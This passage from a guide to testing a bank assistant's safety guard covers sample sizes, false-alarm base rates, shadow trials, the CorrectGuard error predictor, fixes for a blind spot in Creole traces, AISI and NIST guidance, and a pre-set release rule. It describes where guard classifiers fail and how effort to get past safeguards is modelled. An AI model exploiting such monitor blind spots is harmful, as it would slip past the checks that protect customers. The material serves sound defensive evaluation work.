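A perfect score is also weak evidence if the test has too few cases. If the true recall were 95%, the chance of catching 59 out of 59 cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so a perfect score on 59 cases supports a recall above 95% with 95% confidence. If the classifier misses one case, the test needs 93 cases to support the same conclusion. Supporting a recall above 99% at the same confidence level takes 299 cases without a miss.

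All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 200 cases are 40 ideas with five paraphrases each, and the guard's results on paraphrases of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 cases carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. Asking a language model for more variations is an easy way to enlarge a test, but it may add very little information.

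NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a related distinction between accuracy on the fixed questions in a test and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider uncertainty intervals because the test questions are only a sample. If the bank's guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, its score on the 200 cases has no sampling error. The uncertainty is about its accuracy on future customers' messages, which is what the bank cares about.

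NIST also demonstrates mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. They often give narrower intervals but need more assumptions. For the bank, a model that assumed separate effects for language and format would pull the estimate for Creole traces towards the other combinations, so the bank should also report the raw result for each combination.

With 12 combinations, one will look worst by chance even if the classifier performs equally well on all of them. If its true recall were 90% on every combination, the lowest of the 12 results would typically be around 86% or 87%. The 87% on Creole documents is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but chance can't plausibly explain the 46% on Creole traces.

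### Rare misuse and false alarms

A balanced test measures recall and FPR efficiently, but it gives a misleading picture of the alarms that staff will receive. If misuse makes up a share π of the messages, the share of alarms that are true is

precision = π × recall / [ π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR ]

The table shows what happens with a million messages, a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| Share of misuse | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
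|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If one in 10,000 messages is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 112 alarms to find one real case. If the bank receives a million messages a month and each alarm takes two minutes to review, the reviews would take about 336 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. Blocking every flagged message automatically would avoid that work but interrupt almost 10,000 harmless conversations a month. This is a strong reason to have a second classifier recheck what the guard flags.

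For half of the alarms to be true at this rate of misuse, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%. The 200 twins in each combination are too few to confirm such a low rate, which would take about 33,000 harmless messages even if none of them raised a false alarm. The twins are also deliberately difficult, so their FPR is usually higher than the rate on ordinary traffic. The bank needs the twins' FPR to find confusing topics and the ordinary traffic FPR to plan its staffing.

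### A trial on real traffic

Written test cases cover only what their writers thought of. Real messages would be a useful check, but most applications in the Singapore pilot had little historical data. The bank can collect some by running a trial in which the guard scores messages but blocks nothing. To limit the risk, the bank can offer the trial to a small group of customers and have staff approve every transfer.

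Reading only the flagged messages would reveal false alarms but no misses. The bank therefore also samples messages below the threshold. Suppose it gets these results from a million messages:

| Guard's score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 40 | 800 |
| Just below it | 40,000 | 500 | 5 | 400 |
| Far below it | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

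Each harmful message in the sample counts for the number of messages it represents, which is 20 in the top group and 80 in the middle one. The estimated recall is 800 / 1,200, or 67%. But finding no harmful messages among the 1,000 sampled from the bottom group is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 2,850 harmful messages in that group. Recall could then be as low as about 20%.

A trial like this can show that a guard is worse than expected, but it can't easily show that it is good. A serious blind spot would also be in the bottom group, since a guard gives a low score to a harm it doesn't detect, so the bank still needs its written cases.

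Choosing more messages from rare combinations can make the sample more informative, since a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about six Creole traces. A second classifier can also pick out suspicious messages that the guard passed, but this helps only where the two have different blind spots. In Karne's experiment, the classifiers often missed the same softly worded requests.

### Predicting the guard's errors

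A bank's privacy rules may forbid staff from reading customers' messages. *CorrectGuard*, from researchers at Microsoft, is meant for this situation. A separate model receives the text and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. This model learns from labelled public data, so nobody has to label the private messages.

The researchers tested this with 13 datasets, leaving out one at a time. Their best predictors were versions of GPT-5.4 given instructions and ten labelled examples. The table shows the best predictor for each guard, with every dataset weighted equally.

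| Guard | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Guard's accuracy | Predictor's accuracy | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 49% | 6% | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

A baseline that marks every guard verdict as correct would be as accurate as the guard, so the predictor's gain over it is the difference between the two accuracy columns. For Qwen3Guard, the predictor found 61% of the errors, and 57% of the verdicts it flagged as wrong were wrong.

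These gains may reflect GPT-5.4's own skill at classifying the texts more than its ability to predict the guard's errors. There are only two possible labels, so predicting that a verdict is wrong amounts to choosing the opposite label. The predictor is in effect a second safety classifier that also receives the guard's verdict. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 on the texts alone, so it isn't clear whether information about the guard's past errors helped.

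Smaller fine-tuned models did worse, but they produce a probability that can be used to rank the guard's verdicts. If the operator accepts errors in 10% of the verdicts it trusts, the best rankings let it trust 24% to 36% of all verdicts and send the rest for another check. If it accepts errors in 15%, it can trust 38% to 52%. The researchers found these limits using labelled test data, which a bank that can't label its traffic would not have. On the other hand, most of their datasets consist of attacks or harmful requests, and a bank's traffic would contain far more easy cases.

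The probabilities were poorly calibrated on new datasets, with an average gap of at least 20 points between confidence and accuracy. The researchers therefore recommend the method for ranking verdicts but not for estimating a guard's overall accuracy. The bank could use it to choose which messages a stronger automated classifier should check.

Some privacy rules prevent even a model from reading the text. For these cases, the researchers tried a fingerprint, which reduces each text's embedding to a noisy string of ones and zeros. Accuracy changed by −0.5 to +3.1 points compared with trusting the guard. With a 10% error limit, the operator could keep only 14% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard and under 2% of those from the other two guards, so this version is not yet much use to a bank.

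### What to do after a bad result

The bank starts by reading the 108 Creole traces the guard missed. If the investigators now think many of the labels are wrong, the problem is the test. Suppose the labels are correct. The bank then translates all 200 traces into English, and the guard catches 176 of them, or 88%. The guard can recognise these harms, so the language is the likely cause of the misses.

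Lowering the threshold for Creole traces is the easiest fix. The 2% FPR suggests that this might work, because the guard gives low scores to both harmful and harmless traces. The bank tests the lower threshold on a separate set of cases. If recall rises to 88% with an FPR of 6%, a new threshold is enough. If the same recall brings an FPR of 35%, the guard can't separate harmful traces from harmless ones well enough. The guard already has this problem with Creole emails, where a higher threshold would reduce the 20% FPR but also reduce recall.

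Adding training examples can help in that case, provided they include harmless Creole emails and traces as well as harmful ones. But further training can damage what the guard already does well. GuardZoo fine-tuned single guards on five groups of harms one after another, and the guards became worse at naming the right category. Training a small specialist for each new group and updating the router with a fifth of the data preserved performance better.

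Specialists don't always beat a general guard, though. On agent safety, a 0.6-billion-parameter specialist scored 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a general guard of the same size. On non-violent misconduct, probably the closest category to fraud, it scored slightly lower than the general guard, 81.5 to 82.6. These category scores come only from unsafe samples, so they don't measure how many false alarms a specialist would add.

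The bank can also send the difficult inputs to a stronger classifier or a person. With a million inputs a month, it would have about 3,000 Creole traces. At three minutes each, checking them all would take 150 hours a month, or about one full-time job. Checking every trace is feasible for Creole but not for English, which has many times more.

Finally, the bank can restrict the feature. The assistant could answer questions in Creole but leave transfers to branch staff. This removes the risk at once, but it gives Creole-speaking customers worse service, so the bank should treat it as temporary and set a date to review it.

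Whatever it changes, the bank has to retest the guard on new cases, because the old ones have guided the repair and some may be in the training data. It should retest all 12 combinations, because more Creole training could reduce recall in Spanish. The bank writes the extra cases at the start and withholds them until the retest. It should also limit the number of attempts, because a bad guard with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

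### Official guidance

AISI published the most relevant official guidance in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers of advanced AI models:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which users might attempt it, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working over time.
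3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from attempts to break them and from tests on existing datasets, and involve outside experts.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

The bank's procedure fits into these steps, mostly the third. But the principles are about deliberate misuse, and a filter that resists skilled attackers in English can still miss plain requests in Creole. Tests on existing datasets would reveal this only if the datasets included Creole.

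AISI's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, recommends setting thresholds on measures of safeguard effectiveness, so that a result determines whether a developer can release a model. The research behind it, *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and uses that estimate to model the resulting risk. This approach suits severe misuse by determined people. For ordinary blind spots, recall on each combination is easier to measure and explain.

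In the United States, NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers of large general-purpose models gather evidence that a safeguard works before anyone relies on it, and conduct a new assessment after safeguards change. Developers should also record in advance what they will do if the safeguards prove inadequate, and modify or delay the release if they can't manage the risk. The draft suggests a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk anticipated in real use, because people may find new ways to misuse a model after release. The margin should be larger when the risk is more severe or less certain.

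The NAAIMES document covers test design in more detail. Among other things, it recommends matching real conditions of use, calculating how many test items are needed, and comparing automated grading with human judgements on a representative sample. It explicitly excludes safeguard testing and agents, so the bank can use its methods but can't claim to have followed a standard for its own case. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, is closer to the bank's situation. It gives voluntary guidelines for testing finished applications, and undesirable content is one of its five main risks.

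*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closest to recommending separate results for each combination. It calls for results by category of biological risk, false positive rates on harmless prompts, and a separate report for each major way of deploying a model. Reporting results by language and format as well would be a small step, and would have exposed the bank's problem with Creole traces.

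### A release rule written beforehand

The bank writes its release rule before anyone sees the results, when nobody yet knows which features it will delay:

- In every combination, the guard must catch at least 172 of the 200 harmful cases and flag at most 20 of the 200 twins.
- No average can make up for a failed combination.
- A feature that fails in one combination stays off there, or staff approve each use, until the guard passes on new cases.
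- Each version of the guard gets one retest.

The threshold is 172 because catching 172 of 200 puts the lower end of the confidence interval just above 80%, while 171 puts it just below. A guard with a true recall of 80% would pass in a given combination about 2% of the time, and one with a true recall of 90% about 97% of the time. The single retest is there because even a guard with 90% recall in all 12 combinations has a nearly 30% chance of failing at least one.

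Under this rule, the assistant can launch with all its features in English and Spanish. In Creole, it can only answer questions and read documents, because the classifier raises too many false alarms on pasted emails and misses too much in traces.

A stricter rule for transfers would be reasonable, given NIST's advice on margins. If the lower end of the interval for traces had to be above 85%, English would just pass with 180 of 200 cases caught, and Spanish would fail with 178. Two cases are not a meaningful difference between the languages, but any fixed limit will produce close calls. Moving the limit afterwards, or adding Spanish cases until the result improves, would defeat its purpose. If the bank wants the option of a larger test for close results, it has to include that in the rule before testing.

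The person who applies the rule should not be responsible for the launch date, and any exception should come with written reasons. The rule should also state when a pass expires. The bank repeats the test when it changes the guard, the main model or the tools, and when a new kind of input exceeds a set share of its traffic.
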